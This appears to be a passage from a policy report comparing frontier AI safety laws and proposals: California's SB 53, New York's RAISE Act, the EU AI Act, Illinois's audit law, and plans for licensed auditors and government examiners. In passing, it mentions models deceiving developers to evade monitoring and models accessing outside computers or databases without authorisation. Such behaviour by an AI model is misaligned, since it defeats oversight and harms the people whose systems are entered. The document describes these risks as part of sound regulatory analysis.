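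A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing such risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks from using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

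Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are confidential, and they cover the period before release that worried Apollo Research. In the documents it publishes, a company may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

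Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A company would therefore probably not have to report a model that broke into another firm's computers but hurt nobody and deceived nobody. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues cite unauthorised access to outside databases as a danger from models that has already materialised.

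SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A company may not punish or silence an employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees. They do not cover reports to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such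 as METR.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, leaving the Attorney General to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General begin annual reports on incidents and employees' disclosures. These anonymised reports will show how much information the law produces but not which companies it concerns.

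### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amending bill copies the definitions and most of the duties in California's law (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | California | New York |
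|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts enough to believe, that one occurred |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
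| Power to add reporting duties | No general power | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* says the California and New York laws both protect whistleblowers, but the amended New York text does not. The omission matters because each state leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who must learn of a breach before acting on it.

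New York's advantage is its new office, which can require further reports and publications without new legislation. Large developers share the office's cost. They must also file a statement with it that names their owners and points of contact before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement falls short of a licence because the statement contains nothing about safety and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

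Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which also requires an outside audit. MultiState describes the three state laws' definitions, duties and enforcement as nearly identical. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that together they could become a national standard in practice, though federal action might still override them.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company has these duties even if its own policy promises less.

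A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies an agreed way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company writes a framework, sets out in advance how much risk it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It sends the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public sees less than in California, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European system therefore depends on officials reading the documents well.

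The chapter also requires independent evaluators to test the model, as well as the company itself. A company can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies have between two and 15 days to report an incident, with the two-day deadline applying to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must report a serious security breach, including theft of model weights, within five days even if nobody is hurt.

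Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Google and xAI had not promised outside compliance reviews, but by signing they accepted outside evaluation in Europe. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the American companies' signatures among the existing building blocks for a federal law.

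Through the AI Office, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their main duties or for refusing information or access. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act as adopted allowed the Commission to start enforcing them only a year later, so by December 2026 it had had four months to use these powers.

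### What a breach would cost

Whether a fine deters a company depends on its size and on the chance of being caught. In the simplest model, a company gains by breaking its policy if

gain > chance of detection × fine.

A hypothetical company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could gain $48 million, about 5% of one week's revenue, by releasing a model a week early, before it has finished the tests its policy requires. The table uses the highest fine each law allows for a single violation. It assumes that Illinois's fines are on the same scale as New York's, in line with MultiState's description.

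| Law | Highest fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance of detection | Chance of detection that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.1 million | None |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | None |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $0.3 million | None |
| Illinois (assumed) | $1–3 million | $0.1–0.3 million | None |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | $150 million | 3.2% |

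Under the state laws, the company profits even if it is certain to be caught. If all three states imposed their highest fines, it would pay $7 million and keep $41 million. The European fine cancels the gain if the chance of detection is just over 3%.

Lawmakers in California and New York cut their maximum fines before the laws took effect. The maximum in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records that New York also cut its maximums to a tenth: a first violation now costs up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and any later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Even $30 million would not have deterred this company. Unlike a percentage of turnover, a fixed cap does not grow with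 the company, so an amount that would ruin a small developer is a minor expense for a very large one.

The result also depends on how courts count violations, a term SB 53 does not define. If a court treated each day of early release as a separate violation, California's maximum penalty would rise to $7 million. A prosecutor might add charges for a misleading statement or a missing report, but it would take 48 violations to cancel the gain.

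The European figure is the maximum fine. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and a company can challenge them in court, perhaps for years. If the fine were $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to reach 32% before the company lost money. A company that breaches its own framework does not automatically break the AI Act, although the breach would be evidence that it had failed to manage the risk.

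The calculation leaves out other costs, and damage to the company's reputation may be the largest. If news of the breach cost the company just 0.1% of a year's revenue, it would lose $50 million, more than it gained from the breach. But customers and employees can react only to breaches they learn about, and California keeps incident reports and employees' disclosures out of public records. The company's reputation would therefore suffer mainly if a lawsuit or a leak revealed the breach.

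A court order that kept the model off the market for a week could also cancel the gain. But SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, and the law's injunctions protect employees from retaliation, so the Attorney General would need another law to stop a release. New York rules out private lawsuits under the RAISE Act itself. Both states leave companies' other legal duties in place, however, and victims could still sue for negligence and cite the company's breach of its own policy as evidence. Damages after a serious accident could exceed any of these fines, though after a catastrophe they could also exceed what the company can pay.

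The American fines therefore add little to these other pressures on a large developer. The state laws deter breaches mainly by making them easier to discover and prove.

### The incentive to promise less

A company can avoid fines for breaking its policy by promising less. If SB 53 had covered Anthropic's three-month interval between rounds of tests, finishing three days late would have been a violation. Doubling the interval to six months, as Anthropic then did, would have required only a published justification, although the longer interval affected safety far more than the three-day delay.

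Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document they publish to comply with the law. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The law does not require Anthropic to follow the voluntary policy. But it forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, although a company has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith.

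Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", while catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further, arguing that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or circumvented its own commitments in the past two years. The claim about existing law is true of the American laws but not of the AI Act, which requires companies to reduce systemic risk regardless of what their policies say.

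The evidence for the incentive is good, since Karnofsky felt pressure to find models below the thresholds even when Anthropic alone enforced them. A legal penalty would presumably increase that pressure, or the temptation to drop the threshold. The evidence that the laws have made policies vaguer is much weaker. Phrases such as "as appropriate" were common before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic loosened its policy less than two months afterwards, but Karnofsky gave other reasons for the change. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies in 2025, so scoring the same companies again would be a fair test.

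Defenders of the laws can answer that SB 53 requires large developers to write about governance, security and internal use, which they could previously leave out. But it sets no minimum for quality, so a company could comply with a paragraph on each subject that commits it to very little.

Vague policies may themselves break the law. California and New York can both fine a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and New York requires the description to be detailed. If an attorney general convinced a court that a framework without measurable thresholds does not comply, vague drafting would become risky. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the proper level of detail as one of the choices California must make early in carrying out its law. Until an attorney general brings such a case or an agency issues guidance, companies can decide for themselves how much detail to give.

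The most direct remedy is to set minimum standards for what the policies contain. A New York bill introduced in May 2026 would have the state's new office write standards by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" and review them every year (New York State Senate, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes federal standards for the same purpose. According to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026), Newsom, who once said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", proposed baseline safety standards for California on 18 November, along with compulsory outside oversight and an emergency power to shut AI down.

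Minimum standards would reduce some of the flexibility that justified letting companies write the rules, though a yearly review would limit the loss. Officials would also have to say how much catastrophic risk is unreasonable. The companies' own policies offer little help, because they barely define a tolerable level of risk.

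## The case for compulsory audits by licensed independent auditors

A law can require a company to publish its safety policy without requiring anyone to check whether the company follows it. Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General mostly has to wait for a whistleblower, a leak or the company's own report. With compulsory audits, an independent auditor compares the company's records with its promises once a year and signs a report.

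Illinois became the first American state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

Stelling and colleagues conceded that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one that writes well. Voluntary reviews happen only when a company invites them, whereas a legal duty to be audited covers every developer above a certain size. This duty also means that no company gives its rivals an advantage by agreeing to scrutiny.

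Supporters of private auditing expect firms to build expertise faster than a government agency could. Firms can match industry salaries and hire without waiting for a legislature to approve a budget. One firm can also audit several developers and apply what it learns from one to the others. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The collapse shows that auditors have a lot to lose, but that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

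### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private firms to regulate AI goes back to "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety", a 2019 paper by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In their design, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators get a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a licence.

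The licence matters because companies choosing freely might hire the most lenient private regulator. To know when to withdraw it, the government needs an outcome it can measure. Car crashes are frequent enough to measure, but catastrophes caused by frontier AI should never happen, so a strict regulator and a lax one could have identical records for years. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

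### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit of every "large frontier developer". The definition, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue, matches California's. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 under section 99, but section 10(a) says that the duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the auditor would examine, applies "beginning January 1, 2028". Duties with no later date of their own, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers, begin in 2027. Law firms disagree about these dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives them correctly.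 DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect and mentions only the audit as starting later, which wrongly implies that the framework is due in 2027. Cooley wrongly gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the whole law.

The statute also limits the audit to compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a check on compliance with the Act. Section 10 covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state and the whistleblower protections fall outside it, in sections 15 and 20. An auditor would therefore check whether a company followed its own plan for responding to incidents,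 but need not check whether it told the state about them.

The auditor must decide whether the company has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and may recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for carrying out the rules have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kind of information reviewed.

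The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a partner such as Accenture, which is investing in evaluation capacity alongside Anthropic.

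The company must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The text doesn't mention staff interviews or direct tests of the models, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that they count as "materials" or get the company to agree.

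Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company may redact on the same grounds as in California, and must justify its redactions as California requires. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

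As DLA Piper points out, no provision gives the state an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and those grounds might be in the redacted passages. The auditor has no guaranteed right to comment on the redactions either, and the company can impose confidentiality. METR negotiated better terms in its voluntary agreement with Anthropic, which lets it tell the public whether the company's redactions were justified.

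### Supporters and opponents in Illinois

The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reported. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker argued Congress and the president should pass similar laws but had been unwilling to because many of them were captive to special interests. The Transparency Coalition contributed to the bill's wording. OpenAI, which the audits would cover, has endorsed the state laws.

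Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law regulating AI developers. That objection is to regulation by states, but two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would have the federal government license auditors and require large developers to hire them. The Illinois law lets a company follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules require audits at least as strict. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the California and New York laws lack this condition.

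### Licensing in California and Virginia

Illinois does not license its auditors. California and Virginia have both considered licensing auditors, but each state's final law was much weaker than the original bill.

California's SB 813 began close to Clark and Hadfield's design. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces its successive versions. Under the first version, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models as safe and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a strong reason to seek it. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

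A later version replaced these bodies with a state commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written one set of standards for complying with California law and a stricter set for systems that went substantially beyond it. Legislators then dropped the commission too.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and set out procedures for suspending or removing them. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But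 the law does not require developers to hire a recognised organisation or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors' conduct. From 2029, auditors must join a state register before they sell or carry out an audit covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. The official digest describes duties to provide information and remain independent, but no test of competence, and the separate scheme that examines auditors' expertise is optional.

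Virginia's HB 797 would originally have created a state licence for verification organisations (Virginia Public Access Project, *HB797*, 2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders a study of whether a framework for such organisations is feasible and, if so, whether the state could license them. One question for the study is whether anyone can measure the level of risk, which is also the difficulty with applying regulatory markets to frontier AI. Fathom (2026), which promotes the licensing idea, called the law landmark legislation, but this overstates the importance of a law that only orders a study.

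| | Earlier version | Final law | Signed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Approved private bodies certify models; certified developers gain protection in court | State recognises expert auditors; developers need not hire them | 9 September 2026 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors enrol from 2027 and may not take a job with a client for 12 months after an audit | Auditors register from 2029 and may not seek or take a job with a client during an audit | 9 September 2026 | Register due by 1 January 2029 |
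| Virginia HB 797 | State licenses verification organisations | State studies the idea | 8 April 2026 | Report due by 1 November 2026 |

No American state requires frontier developers to be audited by licensed auditors. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. California has a register of auditors, but audits there are voluntary. The federal draft would require audits by licensed auditors, but it is only a discussion draft.

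### AVERI's levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for what such auditors should do is *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and co-authors at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of frontier AI. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole organisation as well as individual models, and would need deep, secure and timely access to private information.

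The plan grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", so readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest is continuous verification, designed to stay reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

In a short audit of one system, the auditor can work largely from test results, documents and model access that the company provides, but has to trust that nothing important is missing. An auditor who accounts for possible deception cannot rely on what the company chooses to provide, and would need independent ways to find out which models exist, what the company is using them for and whether anyone has altered the records.

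An Illinois audit would fall nearer the bottom of this scale because it happens once a year and relies on materials the company hands over under its own security rules. It could catch carelessness and poor record-keeping, but a company determined to hide a training run would have a good chance of succeeding.

An annual audit can also become outdated when a company changes the policy being audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk. If a company revised its legally binding framework as often as Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in 2026, an auditor would first have to work out which promises applied when.

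### A hypothetical audit in 2028

Suppose an invented company, Lakeshore, has trained a model above the computing threshold and had $2 billion in revenue in 2027. Its framework makes three promises:

- to test every frontier model for dangerous biological abilities every three months
- to get a named safety officer's written approval before each significant new internal use of a model
- to strengthen its monitoring "as appropriate"

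In March 2028 Lakeshore hires an accounting firm that has two former AI evaluators on contract. No public body certifies that the firm is competent. Illinois has no list of approved auditors, and California's criteria, even if they are ready, do not bind anyone in Illinois. Lakeshore therefore judges the firm's competence itself, though the Attorney General could later argue that an unqualified firm's work did not count as the required audit.

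Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. It suggests looking to cybersecurity auditors, who could acquire the expertise by 2028.

In May the auditors start reading records in a supervised room at Lakeshore's offices. Lakeshore had 200 occasions that required the safety officer's approval, and on four of them nobody obtained it. The auditors do not know this and check a random sample. The chance that a sample of n cases includes at least one of the four is

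1 − C(196, n) / C(200, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a sample of 30 cases, the chance is 48%. With 100 cases, it is 94%. The Act sets no sample size, so a cheap audit could miss the problem about half the time and still satisfy the letter of the law.

These auditors check 100 cases and find two missing approvals. They also find that one round of biological tests finished 11 days late. They must then decide whether Lakeshore "substantially complied", and because the Act does not define that phrase, two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions. Lakeshore had the approval in 98% of the sampled cases, but if one of the missing approvals was for letting its most capable model run its own experiments, that single lapse could matter more than all the rest.

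For the biological tests, Lakeshore promised in the framework only that it would run them. The auditors can confirm the dates, but not whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability, because Lakeshore didn't promise that and there is no agreed standard for judging it. The promise to strengthen monitoring "as appropriate" is too vague for them to check.

The auditors deliver their report on 1 September. The Act requires Lakeshore to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report, so it could have arrived in 2029. Once Lakeshore receives the report, it must publish its summary and the redacted version within 30 days, by 1 October.

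Lakeshore writes the summary, so it could open with the finding of substantial compliance and mention the missing approvals briefly near the end. It must not make a materially misleading statement about how it followed its framework, but the Act does not specify what a "high-level" summary must include. Lakeshore also has a reason to redact as much as it can justify, because regulators and courts may use audit findings against a company, as Cooley warns its clients.

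The Act does not require Lakeshore to adopt the auditors' recommendations. But the Attorney General can sue over the missing approvals, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the Act. The fines are on the same scale as New York's. Without the audit, the Attorney General would probably never have learned that the approvals were missing.

### Auditing without accepted standards

The Illinois Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to established rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the results. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so critics can fairly say that Illinois has ordered auditors to follow standards that do not exist. The Transparency Coalition, which supports the law, says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that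 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

Supporters can reply that much of the work doesn't need new standards. Auditors in any field know how to draw a sample, trace a decision through the records and check that the right person approved it. The criteria for a compliance audit come from the company's own framework. An auditor could turn those criteria into controls, as Homewood and colleagues propose, without waiting for the science of AI safety to mature.

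The reply does not cover the technical questions. If a company promises "rigorous" testing, an auditor needs some independent idea of what rigour requires. Cotra thinks nobody yet has a settled way to measure loss of control. An auditor's judgement on it would therefore be a personal opinion, which readers used to financial audits might mistake for something firmer.

Supporters also expect standards to develop through practice. Illinois requires each report to describe its methods, which would let auditors compare their work unless companies redact those pages. California's working groups may also help. But their criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, and California's register comes a year later, so the first Illinois auditors will have to work out their own methods.

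That is a reason to read the auditors' first reports with caution, but a weak reason to postpone the audits. Lakeshore's missing approvals were a serious failure that an auditor could find with ordinary methods. Auditors who report which promises they could and could not test would also give the people writing standards a starting point.

### Weak policies that pass

A poor policy can pass a compliance audit. Under the Illinois rules, an auditor would have checked Anthropic's tests against its longer six-month interval without having to ask whether six months was safe. Audits could also give developers more reason to promise less.

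Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial in 2027 would give a company time to fix late tests and missing approvals. It would also identify promises the company could not prove it was keeping, so it could leave them out of the framework that becomes binding in 2028.

The law offers some protection against this. Auditors must assess a company's internal controls in detail, even if its framework says little about them. Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored left out internal audit, so the public could learn a good deal from this part of the report. An auditor could also write that a promise was too vague to test, and an attorney general could use that finding to argue that the framework did not comply with the law. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to point out vagueness, and the recommendations it calls for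 are about ensuring compliance, not making the policy safer.

Another defence of compliance audits is that they are a first step. They would give auditors access to the companies and experience with their records, and a legislature could later ask them to judge whether the policies are good enough. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is discouraging, since California's legislators removed the certification of models as safe from SB 813 before passing it.

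The objection therefore still applies to the Illinois law, but less to auditing in general, because AVERI's plan has auditors judge the practices themselves. To do that, an auditor needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and no American state has set a limit. If auditors set the limit themselves, private firms would decide how much danger the public should bear, and the companies creating that danger would choose and pay those firms.

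## The case for a government examiner with power to stop a model

Supporters of a government examiner argue that only the state has the standing to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, because neither the companies nor the auditors they pay answer to the people a catastrophe would hurt. The state can also compel a company to hand over a model or a document that an invited reviewer could only ask for. If an examiner finds a danger, it can issue a legal order to stop that binds the company even if the company disagrees.

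Fines are a weak substitute for such an order. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). Under the bill, the hypothetical company that gains $48 million by releasing a model a week early would pay at most $7 million for a single violation.

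*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, made an early version of this case two months before Anthropic published the first safety policy. It called self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would have to help create standards and make companies comply with them. It gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and a model can spread quickly once someone publishes or steals it. A single check would miss some of these dangers, so the paper proposed oversight throughout a model's life. Experts would help write the standards, companies would register and report what they were building, and a supervisor would have power to enforce the rules. The strongest option it discussed was requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop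 one. The co-authors included Hadfield, who had proposed regulatory markets, and Brundage, who later worked on AVERI's auditing plan, so some people have supported both private auditing and state enforcement.

### The American proposals compared

By the summer of 2026, there were several American proposals for some kind of examiner, but they differed widely in the powers they would give it. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the fullest plan in August. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way and published the same month, argued that the government should vet the most powerful models before release, as it does medicines, and keep any that fail off the market. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers, backed by the Secretary of Commerce. The lightest of the four proposals is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026),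 published in June.

| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Sexton | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | A federal regulator, which may not lower the safety margin | CAISI | Companies write frameworks; verifiers judge whether they are adequate | CAISI develops standards; companies write frameworks |
| Who examines | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private verifiers | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers with a federal licence | CAISI, and private assessors it certifies |
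| Approval before release | Not as a general rule | Yes | No | No; CAISI must evaluate the model, but the company decides |
| Training and internal use | Covered | Oversight during development, but approval only for public release | Companies report risks from internal use; emergency orders can reach a model in development | Certified assessors review internal use periodically |
| Who can stop a model | Named senior officials, in an emergency | The vetting body | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Only the company |

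OpenAI's blueprint accepts the principle behind the case for an examiner, stating that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. Yet it leaves the decision to release a model with the company, which could go ahead without delay even after a bad evaluation. The company would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded, which would embarrass a company that ignored a serious warning and could help its victims in court.

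Sexton's proposal would bar the release of a model that fails its examination, which is a veto. Sexton denies wanting to give the government a standing veto over models, and says that the White House already has one. The proposal would change the basis for using it, from an official's relationship with a company to a published process applied equally to all companies. Sexton also criticises the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. Under the Act, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model.

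Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Anthropic and Google have also published federal blueprints. Amodei's later call for legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself goes further than OpenAI's blueprint.

The proposals also differ over state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on the same risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let a company follow the federal rule instead of a state's only where the federal one covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. This difference matters a great deal if the federal examiner turns out to be weak. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act, the earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the best federal framework yet proposed, but judges that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

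### Emergency orders and the burden of proof

Americans for Responsible Innovation describes how an emergency order would work. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, officials ordered Lakeshore, the invented company in the audit example, to stop using a model. Lakeshore would have to obey at once. The order would lapse at 9 a.m. on Thursday unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and Lakeshore could appeal the ruling.

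Sexton is less specific and asks that decisions be time-limited and reversible where possible. A company could presumably challenge an order under the FRONTIER Act in federal court, as it can other decisions by a government department. OpenAI's blueprint gives nobody the power to impose a ban, so it needs no appeal process for one.

Requiring evidence of imminent harm protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it may make the emergency power useless in Karnofsky's "grey zone", when nobody can prove that a model is either safe or dangerous. In that period, the model goes ahead if the government must prove danger, but waits if the company must prove safety, as under Sexton's approval rule.

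Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to cover part of the grey zone without a general approval rule. Each company's framework would have to state when the company would stop development or release, and the company would halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The plan does not specify who may open such a dispute. An examiner who could open one alone would have something close to a veto, without having to show an emergency.

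Approval before release comes too late for a model that a company is already using internally. Apollo Research's objection to testing only the final version applies equally to government testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore counts internal use as deployment, subject to the same standards and examinations. It would also require companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people check. If there were a material change between reports, the company would have to file again within four business days.

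Under such a rule, officials would probably have known about automated research at Anthropic before the company's securities filing in November 2026. But filings under the rule would be confidential, apart from public summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight, so an outside scientist of the kind Cotra has in mind would still see little of the evidence.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

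Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the regulator would base its minimum standard on companies' published commitments, technical analysis by CAISI, independent research and its examiners' findings. Proven practice would inform the minimum but not limit how high it could be set, and one company's stronger safeguard could become the rule for all of them. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved, but only if the public's margin of safety did not shrink. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to convince the regulator that doubling its testing interval would not reduce safety.

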